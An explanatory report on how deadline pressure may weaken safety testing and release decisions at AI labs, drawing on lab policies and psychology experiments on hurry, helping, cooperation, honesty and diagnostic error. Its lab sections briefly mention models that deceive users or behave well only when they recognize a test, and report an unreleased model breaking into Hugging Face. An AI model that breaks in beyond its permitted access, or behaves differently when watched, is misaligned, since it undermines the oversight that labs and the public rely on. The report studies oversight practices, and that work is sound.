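# How a culture of urgency affects safety judgment in AI development teams

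## What urgency and safety judgment mean in an AI lab

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, and someone decides whether to release it. The testers look for abilities that could help a criminal, such as finding security holes in computer systems, and for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving the user. A *safety judgment* is a decision about whether a system is safe enough to train further, use or release, including how people notice and weigh problems before deciding. The people who make these judgments are often working toward a launch date. Whether time pressure makes them worse at finding, weighing and reporting faults is a question more about people and organizations than about machines, and much of the evidence comes from outside AI.

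### Deadlines, felt pressure and norms

"Urgency" is a loose word, and researchers have studied several different things under it.

A *time constraint* is a limit on the time available for a task, whether or not anyone feels it. A driver who pays for two hours of parking and needs ten minutes has a time constraint but no reason to think about it. *Time pressure* is the felt need to hurry because the time available seems too short. The same driver feels it with five minutes left on the meter and a long queue at the pharmacy. Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson made this distinction, as reported in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019). Any deadline is a constraint, but it becomes pressure only when it is stressful enough that the person feels a need to cope with it.

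The plan of that clinical study shows that the same time limit can make a clinician feel rushed on one question and not on the next. It called for 96 clinicians and final-year medical students to answer medical questions with a search engine, under a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. Clinicians in an earlier study had needed about six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so van der Vegt and colleagues expected the three-minute limit to create pressure on 84% of questions and the six-minute limit on only half.

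How rushed people feel presumably depends on how the time they need compares with the time they have. *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, by Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, compares three models of this: a ratio, a difference and a relative difference. Being two days short is the same difference on a three-day job as on a three-month job, but the ratios are very different. The paper also includes self-imposed deadlines, which matter for AI labs because a company normally picks its own launch date.

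The distinction between constraint and pressure is not perfectly clear. *The impact of time limitation* reports an experiment on choosing the shortest queue, in which some people did worse with a time limit regardless of how tight it was. Even a generous deadline may therefore hurt some people's performance.

The other two do not require a deadline. An *urgency norm* is a shared expectation in a group that speed comes first and that delay needs a justification. In a busy restaurant kitchen, for example, a cook has to justify remaking a plate but not sending it out. *Production pressure* is pressure to put output or schedule ahead of other aims, including safety. A delivery firm that pays drivers by the parcel, for example, puts pressure on them to skip checking their tires. Production pressure comes from targets, pay and managers and may ease when they change, whereas colleagues can keep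 up an urgency norm after the target that started it is gone.

### From a trained model to a release

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, identified twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks. Nine set out when evaluations happen, and nine named conditions for halting a release. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is detailed enough to follow a model through the company's procedure step by step. The procedure described here predates the rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

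The path starts with capability evaluations. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a safety judgment. OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the scores with thresholds they set beforehand. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would also try to get around refusals. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Another week of testing can raise the estimate of the model's abilities but cannot lower it, so if testers stop early to meet a launch date, any resulting error will be an underestimate.

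AI labs sometimes underestimate their models. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do. Hurry may not have caused that mistake, since people also misjudge models when they have plenty of time.

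Behavior evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers search for bad behavior. Researchers have to judge whether an odd transcript is a fluke or a sign of a wider problem, and whether the model behaved well only because it recognized a test. Fixed tests are quick to rerun, but working out why a model did something strange takes an unpredictable amount of time, and a launch date cuts into the time for that work.

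Red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model fail, is more open-ended still. Under the framework, OpenAI classes it as a "deep dive", along with expert consultations and laboratory studies in biology. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, can ask for a deep dive when the automated results leave doubt. Nobody can speed up a cell culture, so asking for a laboratory study late in the schedule in effect means asking for a delay.

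An *external evaluator* is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work. OpenAI commits to outside testing of capabilities where it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The company decides when evaluators get access, and they can influence the release only before it happens. Some of their findings appear in the *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI includes summaries of outside assessments in the card, and supports assessors in publishing more after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. The card comes out with the model, so its writers and the testers have the same deadline.

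OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the evidence in two documents, a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections against severe harm from those capabilities. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. Two provisions matter when a launch is hurried. The group is to "strive" to recommend steps that are as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, and it cannot hold up a launch by taking its time, because the company's leadership may decide without it. Who prepares the evidence has also been in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI responded that the team remains.

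The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, gives the final sign-off and may accept whatever risk is left. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet new laws, OpenAI must also write down why that risk is acceptable and what could make the reasoning fail. A board committee above the chief executive can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before a summit in Paris. This is an example of *stop authority*, the recognized power of a person or body to halt work or a release. Still, the person who normally decides also answers for the schedule and the revenue.

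Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a somewhat different process. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. The reports appear every three to six months rather than with each launch, so the analysis depends less on the launch date. However, a model significantly more capable than earlier ones still needs its own published analysis when it is released to the public, so the launch date still sets the deadline for the models that matter most.

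Labs now face safety decisions during training as well as at release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success.

How a deadline affects safety judgment depends a good deal on what happens when time runs out. OpenAI's monitoring system for its strongest models now pages staff when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff may well feel rushed by such a short limit, but unfinished work leads to a stop. With a launch date, the model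 usually ships unless somebody has found a reason it should not. A company can reverse this default for evaluations too. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under a rule like that, missing evidence counts against the release, although someone still has to be willing to say that the evidence is missing.

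### Where the urgency comes from

Rivals are the most obvious source of urgency, and the companies' own rules take them into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided it confirms this rigorously, says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and that it would strongly consider pausing anyway. By this argument, delay can hurt safety as well as sales, which makes it harder for a tester to justify asking for two more weeks.

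Money creates urgency on a larger scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. It also describes a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. People inside a lab feel urgency most directly through computing time, since expensive machines sit idle while people think. OpenAI wrote that tighter security for its research had brought "great cost and delays", and put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

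The belief that very powerful AI is close can lead people to favor either speed or caution. Someone who thinks the next year will decide who controls the technology will see a month's delay as a large loss. But Axios reports that Leo Gao, a technical employee of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and concluded that the labs must coordinate to slow down.

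Labs can still slow down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. But it did so after a break-in and an alarming test result, so this is little evidence of how a lab treats a tester who has a mild doubt and no incident to point to.

### How hurry could harm the judgment

There are three plausible routes, and they call for different remedies.

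The most obvious effect of urgency is less time to test. A time constraint alone is enough to cause this, even if everyone on the team is calm. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every thousand attempts, and that attempts are independent. A team that makes 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.999^500). With 3,000 attempts the chance is 95%. The shorter test reduces *evaluation rigor*, meaning how likely an evaluation is to find a fault that is there and how well its result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A company can partly make up for the lost time by using more machines and testers in parallel, but not where the work has to happen in sequence, as when one strange result suggests the next test.

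Narrower attention, by contrast, depends on people feeling the pressure. Studies reviewed by van der Vegt and colleagues found that hurried people search less deeply across the alternatives and use fewer pieces of information. In one study of 34 general practitioners in a Greek town, doctors under time pressure asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly. The equivalent in an AI lab would be a tester who works through the list of known failures but never follows up on a strange transcript. The same review also reports that people under heavy pressure relied more on negative information, so a hurried reviewer might take a fault that has already been found more seriously but be less likely to find the next one. None of these studies involved AI testing.

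The last route is that people become less willing to report concerns or to hear them. Organization researchers use *voice* for employees raising concerns or ideas with people who can act, and *escalation* here means passing a concern to someone with the power to act on it. An urgency norm can suppress both even when there is plenty of time, because the person who speaks up has to justify the delay. A manager under production pressure also has a motive to find the concern unconvincing. Both companies give staff formal channels. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers more than one recipient and promises protection from retaliation, while OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about how it follows its framework. But these channels are mainly for breaches of policy or problems in carrying it out. A doubt such as "I don't quite trust this result" does not clearly fit either category, and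 it is probably the more common worry in the last days before a launch. Anthropic's internal review of each Risk Report, in which reviewers are asked for weaknesses in method, suits that kind of doubt better. Adding a week to the schedule would help with the shortage of tests, but it might not make people more willing to voice their doubts.

### What different kinds of study can show

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people more or less time, so they can attribute a difference in results to time pressure. But the tasks are short, the participants are often strangers to each other, and no launch depends on them. Experiments can also mislead, for instance when researchers discard late answers and so end up comparing different sorts of people. A natural experiment relies on a rule or an accident of scheduling, such as a deadline that applies to some inspectors' cases and not to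 others. The work and the stakes are real, but the comparison is valid only if the cases were otherwise alike. Field studies use surveys or observation and can follow norms and production pressure over months, which a laboratory session can hardly do. However, a team that reports both high pressure and poor safety may simply be badly run. Case reports, including accident inquiries and former employees' accounts, give the most detail on how a particular warning got lost. Investigators write them mostly after something has gone wrong, so hurried projects that turned out fine are missing. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) noted how little research there was on managers, even though laboratory studies had often found that time pressure harms decisions. The gap is wider for AI labs, where nobody appears to have run a controlled study of urgency. The causal evidence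 therefore has to come from other kinds of work, and how well it applies to AI labs depends on which of the three routes it concerns.

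## Experiments on whether hurried people help, cooperate and stay honest

A tester who notices something odd in a transcript an hour before a deadline has to decide whether to interrupt a task that other people are waiting for. Psychologists have studied a similar choice, in which people in a hurry could stop to help a sick stranger. They have also tested whether hurry makes people less generous or less honest, mostly in games for small sums of money. The experiments on helping found large effects in small samples. The much larger body of work on cooperation and honesty gives only weak evidence that hurry makes people behave worse.

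### The man in the alley

Darley and Batson (1973) based the experiment in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which robbers leave a man half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite (a temple official) pass him by, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops and looks after him. Darley and Batson guessed that the priest and the Levite were probably in more of a hurry than the Samaritan, since they were prominent men with full calendars.

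The participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Sixty-seven filled in questionnaires about their religion, and the researchers scheduled 47 of them for the experiment in December 1970. The researchers excluded four students who had become suspicious and three for whom something had gone wrong with the procedure, which left 40 in the analysis.

Each student had a few minutes to prepare a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent the student to the building next door to record it. He told some students that they were late and that people had expected them a few minutes earlier, others that everything was ready and they should go right over, and the rest that there would be a short wait but they might as well head across.

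The route led through an alley, where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If the student stopped, he explained that he had just taken a pill for a respiratory condition and only needed to rest. The man was working for the researchers, did not know which remark the student had heard, and scored each student from 0 to 5:

- 0: did not notice that he might need help
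- 1: noticed, but offered nothing
- 2: did not stop, but helped indirectly, for example by telling the assistant in the next building
- 3: stopped and asked whether he needed help
- 4: insisted on taking him inside, then left
- 5: refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as for coffee

Anything from 2 upward counted as help.

| Hurry | Offered help | Average score |
|---|---|---|
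| Low | 5 of 8 (63%) | 3.0 |
| Intermediate | 10 of 22 (45%) | 1.8 |
| High | 1 of 10 (10%) | 0.7 |

The head counts can be calculated from the percentages and averages that Darley and Batson reported. The middle group is large because of a mistake in the random assignment. Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

Popular accounts tend to simplify the experiment. *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, by Lyons-Padilla, describes 67 students in two groups, all preparing to speak on the parable. This overstates the experiment's size and omits the comparison between the two topics, which became the most disputed part.

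### Failing to see, or having somewhere to be

Why did the hurried students walk on? Darley and Batson offered two explanations, and thought that each fitted some of the students.

One possible explanation is that hurrying affected the students' attention. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help, but many had apparently not realized this in the alley. They had seen him without recognizing that they had a decision to make. Darley and Batson compared this to what the psychologist Edward Tolman called a "narrowing of the cognitive map".

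Other students arrived at the next building looking anxious, which suggests that they had understood the situation and decided to keep going. Darley and Batson did not think these students were callous. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so stopping to help would have meant letting the experimenter down.

The difference between the two explanations matters to anyone running a testing team. Telling hurried testers that they are free to stop will not help much if they fail to take in what they see, but it might help a great deal if they do take it in but feel bound to the person waiting.

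In *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978), Batson and five colleagues tried to separate the explanations. They again sent students, this time 40 male undergraduates, past someone in apparent distress and told only some of them to hurry. They also told some students that their data were essential to the researcher and told others that the data were not essential. Among students who thought their data were essential, 10% of the hurried and 50% of the unhurried offered help. Among the other students, 70% of the hurried and 80% of the unhurried did.

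Hurry made little difference unless someone was relying on the student. This favors conflict over failure to notice as the explanation, because a rushing student should miss things whether or not his data matter. But it doesn't settle the question, because a student who believes his data are essential may also feel more rushed and therefore notice less. Even among students who had plenty of time, fewer helped (50%) when they thought the researcher needed them.

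### How much can 40 students show?

All of these percentages come from very few people. One of the ten hurried seminarians helped, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. Five of the eight unhurried seminarians helped, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%. If hurry made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one more hurried student had stopped, that figure would have been about 9%.

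The follow-up split the same number of participants across four groups, so it has the same weakness. It is still a second experiment in which hurried people helped less, though it was run by one of the same researchers. Direct replications by independent teams seem to be rare or nonexistent, which is surprising for such a well-known finding. The direction of the effect is believable, but 63% and 10% are not reliable estimates of what would happen elsewhere.

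The claim that the parable made no difference has weaker support. Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping behavior", but 10 of the 19 students who had prepared that talk offered help, against 6 of the 21 who had prepared the other one. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is an increase of about 80%. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 40 people spread over six combinations of hurry and topic, only a very large effect would have been. Anthony Greenwald had made a similar objection in 1975. He reanalyzed the data with Bayesian methods, which can weigh evidence for an effect against evidence for no effect, and found that the data did not support Darley and Batson's conclusion and, if anything, suggested that the parable had increased helping.

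The effect may also have depended on hurry. Unhurried students who had just read the parable scored 3.8 on average, the highest of any combination, while hurried ones scored 1.0. This is weak evidence, since the averages imply that these groups had only five and four members. But the data also fall well short of showing that good principles do nothing for people in a rush, which is the popular moral of the study. The questionnaires about religion did not predict who would help, but a sample this small could easily have missed a moderate relationship between character and helping.

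### Do people cooperate more when they decide fast?

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more money when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that hurry doesn't simply make people more selfish. They argued that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in everyday life, and that people need time to notice when selfishness would benefit them more.

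One of their experiments used a public goods game. Four strangers each receive $4 and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others give theirs, that player ends up with $10 and the others with $6 each. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who kept to the time limits, the fast group gave about 15 percentage points more of their money.

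Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, following a plan they had published in advance and Rand had helped prepare. They again found a clear gap, of 10.37 points, when they analyzed the data in the original way. The gap disappeared when they included every participant (−0.37 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86).

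The difference arises because excluding everyone who broke the time rule removes most people from the fast condition but few from the slow one. About 66% of people in the fast condition took longer than 10 seconds, whereas only 7.5% of those in the slow condition answered too soon.

Excluding people who miss the time limit can make time pressure appear to increase giving even when it has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 80% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%, with or without a time limit. Random assignment puts the same mix in both conditions, so both average 65%. If the slow deciders miss the 10-second limit and are dropped, the average in the fast condition rises to 80% while the slow condition stays at 65%, which creates a false 15-point effect. The assumption that quick deciders give more is realistic, since Rand and his colleagues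 had found that pattern themselves.

The exclusions reversed the result in the University of Copenhagen data. Among all participants, those who were hurried gave less than those who were delayed, 53.5% against 61.0%. After the exclusions, the 42 of 107 hurried participants who remained had given 73.3%, while the 100 of 109 delayed participants who remained had given 60.0%.

Counting everyone has a drawback too. If two-thirds of the hurried group missed the limit, the comparison measures the effect of telling people to hurry, which may be smaller than the effect of real hurry. But the instruction did speed people up. In Copenhagen the average decision took 13 seconds with the limit and 27 without it, and most of the other laboratories had similar figures. A real increase in giving could have vanished from the full comparison only if the people who missed the limit reacted in the opposite direction,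 and Bouwmeester and colleagues knew of no evidence for that.

Time pressure may still have a small effect on cooperation. Rand's own 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found a positive link between intuition and cooperation. In the studies that used time pressure, however, the difference was only 1.3 points when all participants were counted, compared with 4.3 points among those who complied with the time limit.

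A 10-second limit also may not make people decide intuitively. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, notes that participants can think for as long as they like on the instruction screen before the clock starts, and that 10 seconds is a long time for a gut reaction. Some researchers now let people practice answering quickly, or charge them for every second they take, so that fewer miss the limit.

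An AI lab could easily make the same selection mistake with its own records. Suppose a company compares rushed evaluations with unhurried ones, but includes only the rushed ones that finished on time. Evaluations often run late because someone found something and followed it up. Leaving those out would make rushed evaluations appear to find fewer faults, even if the deadline had not changed what anyone noticed. A safer comparison includes every evaluation that started under a tight schedule, whether or not it finished on time.

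### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Stopping for the sick man in the seminary experiment took minutes that a late student did not have. In the money game, moving a slider to give away $3 took no longer than moving it to give away nothing, so hurry only shortened the time for thinking. This difference probably matters a lot. The null result from 21 laboratories is therefore good evidence that a short deadline does not make people stingier, but it provides very little evidence about whether they will interrupt their work.

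*Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* supports this reading. In an experiment it reports, some people were asked to recall an occasion when spending time on someone else had felt like losing their own time, and others an occasion when it had not. The second group was then more willing to help a friend. Similarly, *Distinct benefit frames generate divergent effects of time scarcity mindset* cites studies in which people who felt short of time did fewer things for purely altruistic reasons, and others in which they cooperated more.

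Findings in the wider literature are mixed, and what a person gives up by helping cannot explain all of them. Capraro covers field experiments, including one with a lost glove, in which time pressure made passers-by more helpful, and several experiments on giving that found no effect. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion*, an article on helping in young children, describes the findings on adults as contradictory. One study it cites found that time pressure increased selfishness by making people more inclined to avoid information. This may be the most worrying possibility for safety testing, where a person can avoid an awkward result by not running another test.

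### Honesty

Hurry might also make people less honest. In *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)* (2012), Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer described two experiments in which people rolled a die under a cup, where nobody else could see it, and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. The researchers could not tell whether any individual lied, but honest reports of a fair die should average 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people lied.

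In one experiment, participants rolled a die several times and were supposed to report only the first roll. The extra rolls gave them an excuse to lie, since someone who rolls a two and then a five can half-persuade himself that the five counts. Participants lied whether or not they were under time pressure, but they lied more when they were. In the other experiment, participants rolled only once and so didn't have this excuse. Those in a hurry still inflated their reports, while those with plenty of time did not. The researchers concluded that people automatically serve their own interests and need time to be honest.

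Each experiment had only 72 participants. In 2020, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues published two preregistered replications of the single-roll experiment, with 428 and 297 participants, and found no increase in cheating under time pressure in either. The data from the first replication were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one, and the data from the second were about 10 times more likely.

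A 2019 meta-analysis by Köbis, Shalvi and colleagues gives more support to the original idea. It combined experiments that pushed people toward intuition through methods such as time pressure or giving them something else to remember. When the victim of the lie was abstract, such as the experimenter's budget, these methods multiplied the odds of lying by about 1.5, which would raise the share of people who lie from 40% to about 49%. They had no significant effect when the lie hurt a specific person, though far fewer studies tested this. Results also varied widely between studies.

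It is hard to know which kind of victim the users of an AI model resemble, because they are real people but a tester will never meet most of them. Colleagues can rerun an engineer's test, but nobody can check the die rolls in these experiments, so the two are a poor match. The best direct tests of time pressure also found no effect on honesty. This evidence gives little reason to expect that a tight schedule will make honest engineers lie.

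### An engineer on the way to a deadline

The alley experiment resembles a testing team's last days before a launch more closely than the games do. In both the alley and the launch, the sign of trouble is ambiguous, looking into it takes time, and somebody is waiting. On this evidence, an engineer may pass over a strange result without being careless or dishonest, either because she didn't stop to work out what it meant or because she felt obliged to give the launch team her numbers by five o'clock. The 1978 results also suggest that telling testers how much everyone is counting on them could make them less willing to stop and investigate, even when the schedule is comfortable.

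Other features of the work should weaken the effect. A tester's job is to find faults, whereas the seminarians had not come to look for sick people. The seminarians also had only one chance to act, while an engineer can save the transcript and return to it the next morning. She can also tell a colleague in a minute, much as a seminarian could score 2 by mentioning the man to the assistant next door. Whether people at work actually do tell someone, and whether hurry impairs skilled work such as diagnosis and review, are separate questions.

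The experiments also didn't test the effects of prolonged hurry. The seminarians were late for only a few minutes, while people in a lab with a strong urgency norm may feel late for months. They could learn to cope with that, or they could stop noticing what they neglect.

Managers who know about this research may still underestimate the effect of hurry when they plan a schedule. Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, had people read about the seminary experiment and then predict who would help in similar situations. Their predictions only weakly reflected its finding that hurried people are less likely to help.

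## Experiments on deliberation and error detection under time pressure

A tester who stops to look at an odd transcript still has to decide whether it shows a fault, and she can take two minutes or two hours to do so. Psychologists have studied this tradeoff between speed and accuracy for more than a century, and they have a mathematical model of it that works well for simple choices. Experiments on skilled work are much rarer, and most of them involve doctors. Heavy time pressure made doctors miss more in several of these experiments, while milder pressure often made people faster with no measurable loss of accuracy.

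### How a lower standard of evidence produces errors

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory decisions in 1978, describes a choice between two answers, such as "fault" and "no fault". Evidence comes in small, noisy pieces, and the person keeps a running total of it, starting from zero. If the total reaches a, she gives the right answer. If it reaches −a, she gives the wrong one. The total drifts toward the right answer at an average rate v, which is higher for easier problems, while random noise of strength s pushes it up and down along the way. Two formulas follow:

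error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(va/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The threshold a is the amount of evidence she requires before deciding, and it is the part of the model she can control most.

With v = s = 1 and a threshold of 1.5, she is wrong about 5% of the time and takes 1.36 units of time on average. Halving the threshold to 0.75 cuts her average decision time to 0.48 units, about 65% less, but raises her error rate to 18%. She is just as capable as before but stops sooner, so a run of misleading evidence is more likely to lead her to the wrong answer.

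Extra time has diminishing returns. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 3 more than doubles the decision time, to 2.99 units, but can remove at most five percentage points of error. Losing some time therefore barely affects the accuracy of someone with a generous schedule, but each further cut greatly increases errors for someone who is already rushed.

The cost of hurrying also depends on how hard the problem is:

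| Problem | Errors with a = 1.5 | Errors with a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (v = 2) | 0.2% | 5% |
| Medium (v = 1) | 5% | 18% |
| Hard (v = 0.25) | 32% | 41% |

Time pressure harms performance most on problems of moderate difficulty. People solve very easy problems even in a hurry, and they do badly on very hard ones however long they take. An experiment that uses only very easy or very hard problems can easily miss a real effect of time pressure.

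The model fits choices that take a second or two, so it is only an analogy for diagnosis or testing. A tester has to run something to get evidence, whereas in the model it arrives by itself. Hurry may also reduce the quality of the evidence. When Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) told people to answer fast, the drift rate fell along with the threshold, as if they were both taking in the material less well and stopping earlier. If v in the example fell from 1 to 0.8 while the threshold halved, the error rate would be 23% instead of 18%.

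### What hurried people leave out

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people use information under time pressure. Participants chose among gambles on a screen that hid each prize and probability until they moved the cursor over it, so the researchers could record what they looked at, for how long and in what order. With 25 seconds per choice, participants mostly sped up and skipped a little information. With 15 seconds, they also skipped a good deal of it and tended to switch from examining one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on a single feature, such as the chance of winning.

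Switching to a simpler decision rule can be the right response to time pressure. In computer simulations by Payne and his colleagues, the rule that weighed all the information was the most accurate when time was unlimited. When time ran out before it finished, it did worse than simple rules that began with the most important feature.

Suppose a tester has one hour to review twenty transcripts, each of which takes ten minutes to read properly. She can read six, or skim all twenty for three minutes each and look only for the failure that worries her most. Skimming is probably the better way to catch that failure, but it is a poor way to catch one nobody has thought of.

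Experienced professionals sometimes make up for a less thorough assessment by arranging a later check. Mason, Locke and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, describe interviews with 21 general practitioners who worked out of hours. The doctors used the word "firefighting" for dealing with the immediate problem, stopping the collection of information, and making sure that the patient had a reliable way to get help if things got worse. An AI company can likewise monitor a model closely after release, but any harm it detects will already have begun.

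### Doctors who think they are behind

In 2016, ALQahtani and colleagues gave written cases to 42 physicians and made half of them believe they were falling behind schedule. Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022) later borrowed the procedure and described it in detail in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. After each case, the screen showed a green bar for the cases still to do and a red bar for the time left, with messages such as "Fast, but you are still behind schedule." The bars did not depend on the doctor's actual speed.

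The experiment is unusually relevant to a culture of urgency because the researchers made some doctors feel late when they weren't short of time. Those doctors spent over a third less time on each case and made 37% more errors than the others.

*Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2018) reports a second randomized experiment, which the same group ran to find out why. The doctors under time pressure again did worse. They rated their stress at 5.80 on average, against 4.69 in the other group, and came up with about a quarter fewer plausible diagnoses. ALQahtani and colleagues concluded that pressure causes errors by raising stress and reducing how many diagnoses a doctor considers. The experiment supports the effect of pressure on both, but it is less certain that these changes caused the errors, because the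 researchers did not randomly assign doctors to think of more or fewer diagnoses. Still, considering fewer diagnoses could plausibly lead to errors, since a doctor who never thinks of the right one cannot choose it, however carefully she weighs the others.

Time pressure also limits how much people gain from looking things up. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) reports the search-engine experiment mentioned earlier, with its three-, six- and nine-minute limits. In it, 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses answered 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge, then answered them again using a search engine for medical research. After each question, they rated whether they had had enough time.

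| How rushed people felt | Correct before searching | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 31% | 41% |
| Somewhat | 35% | 55% |
| Little or not at all | 36% | 65% |

Searching nearly doubled the share of correct answers when people had enough time and helped much less when they did not. Rushed people were also more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one after searching. Testers therefore have reason to doubt that a quick look at the evidence is always better than none.

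Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the time limits at random, but they grouped these results by how rushed people felt. People also tend to feel rushed when a question baffles them, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of the question. The different starting points explain only about 5 of the 24 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, and the rest could still reflect questions that were harder to research.

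Radiologists' work is closer to finding faults, because they search an image for something that may not be there. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists each read 12 abdominal scans at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60, and four of the five radiologists missed more at the higher speed. The effect is large, but five people are a weak basis for a general estimate. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin have complained that many studies of reading speed use few readers and few images, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*.

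Time pressure may also change which mistakes people make. Edwards and colleagues had fourteen radiologists read 90 images in three batches at different speeds, and false alarms became less common under pressure. One possible reason is that reporting nothing is quicker than describing a suspected abnormality, so a rushed reader may want stronger evidence before mentioning one. AI testers have a similar incentive, because they have to reproduce and write up a suspected fault but not a clean result. A drop in false alarms during a busy launch could therefore look like better testing when testers are letting more real faults through.

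Most of the radiologists in that experiment coped with half their usual time but said they could not have kept it up. Short experiments therefore probably understate the effects of months of hurry.

### Why other experiments found no harm

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) asked 204 Canadian doctors in training to diagnose 20 cases on a computer. They told one cohort to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick cohort averaged 69 seconds per case and got 44.5% right, while the careful cohort averaged 89 seconds and got 45.0% right.

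This is good evidence that telling people to slow down does little by itself, but weaker evidence that hurry is harmless. The cohorts came from different years, so the researchers had not assigned doctors to them at random, and the quicker doctors spent only about 22% less time. In the worked example with v = s = 1, a 22% cut in time raises the error rate from about 5% to 8%, while a 65% cut raises it to 18%. The radiologists who missed more scans had only half their usual time, and the doctors who thought they were late had cut theirs by more than a third. Three studies with different tasks cannot establish how errors rise as time is cut, but the pattern fits the idea that the first minutes people cut are the least valuable.

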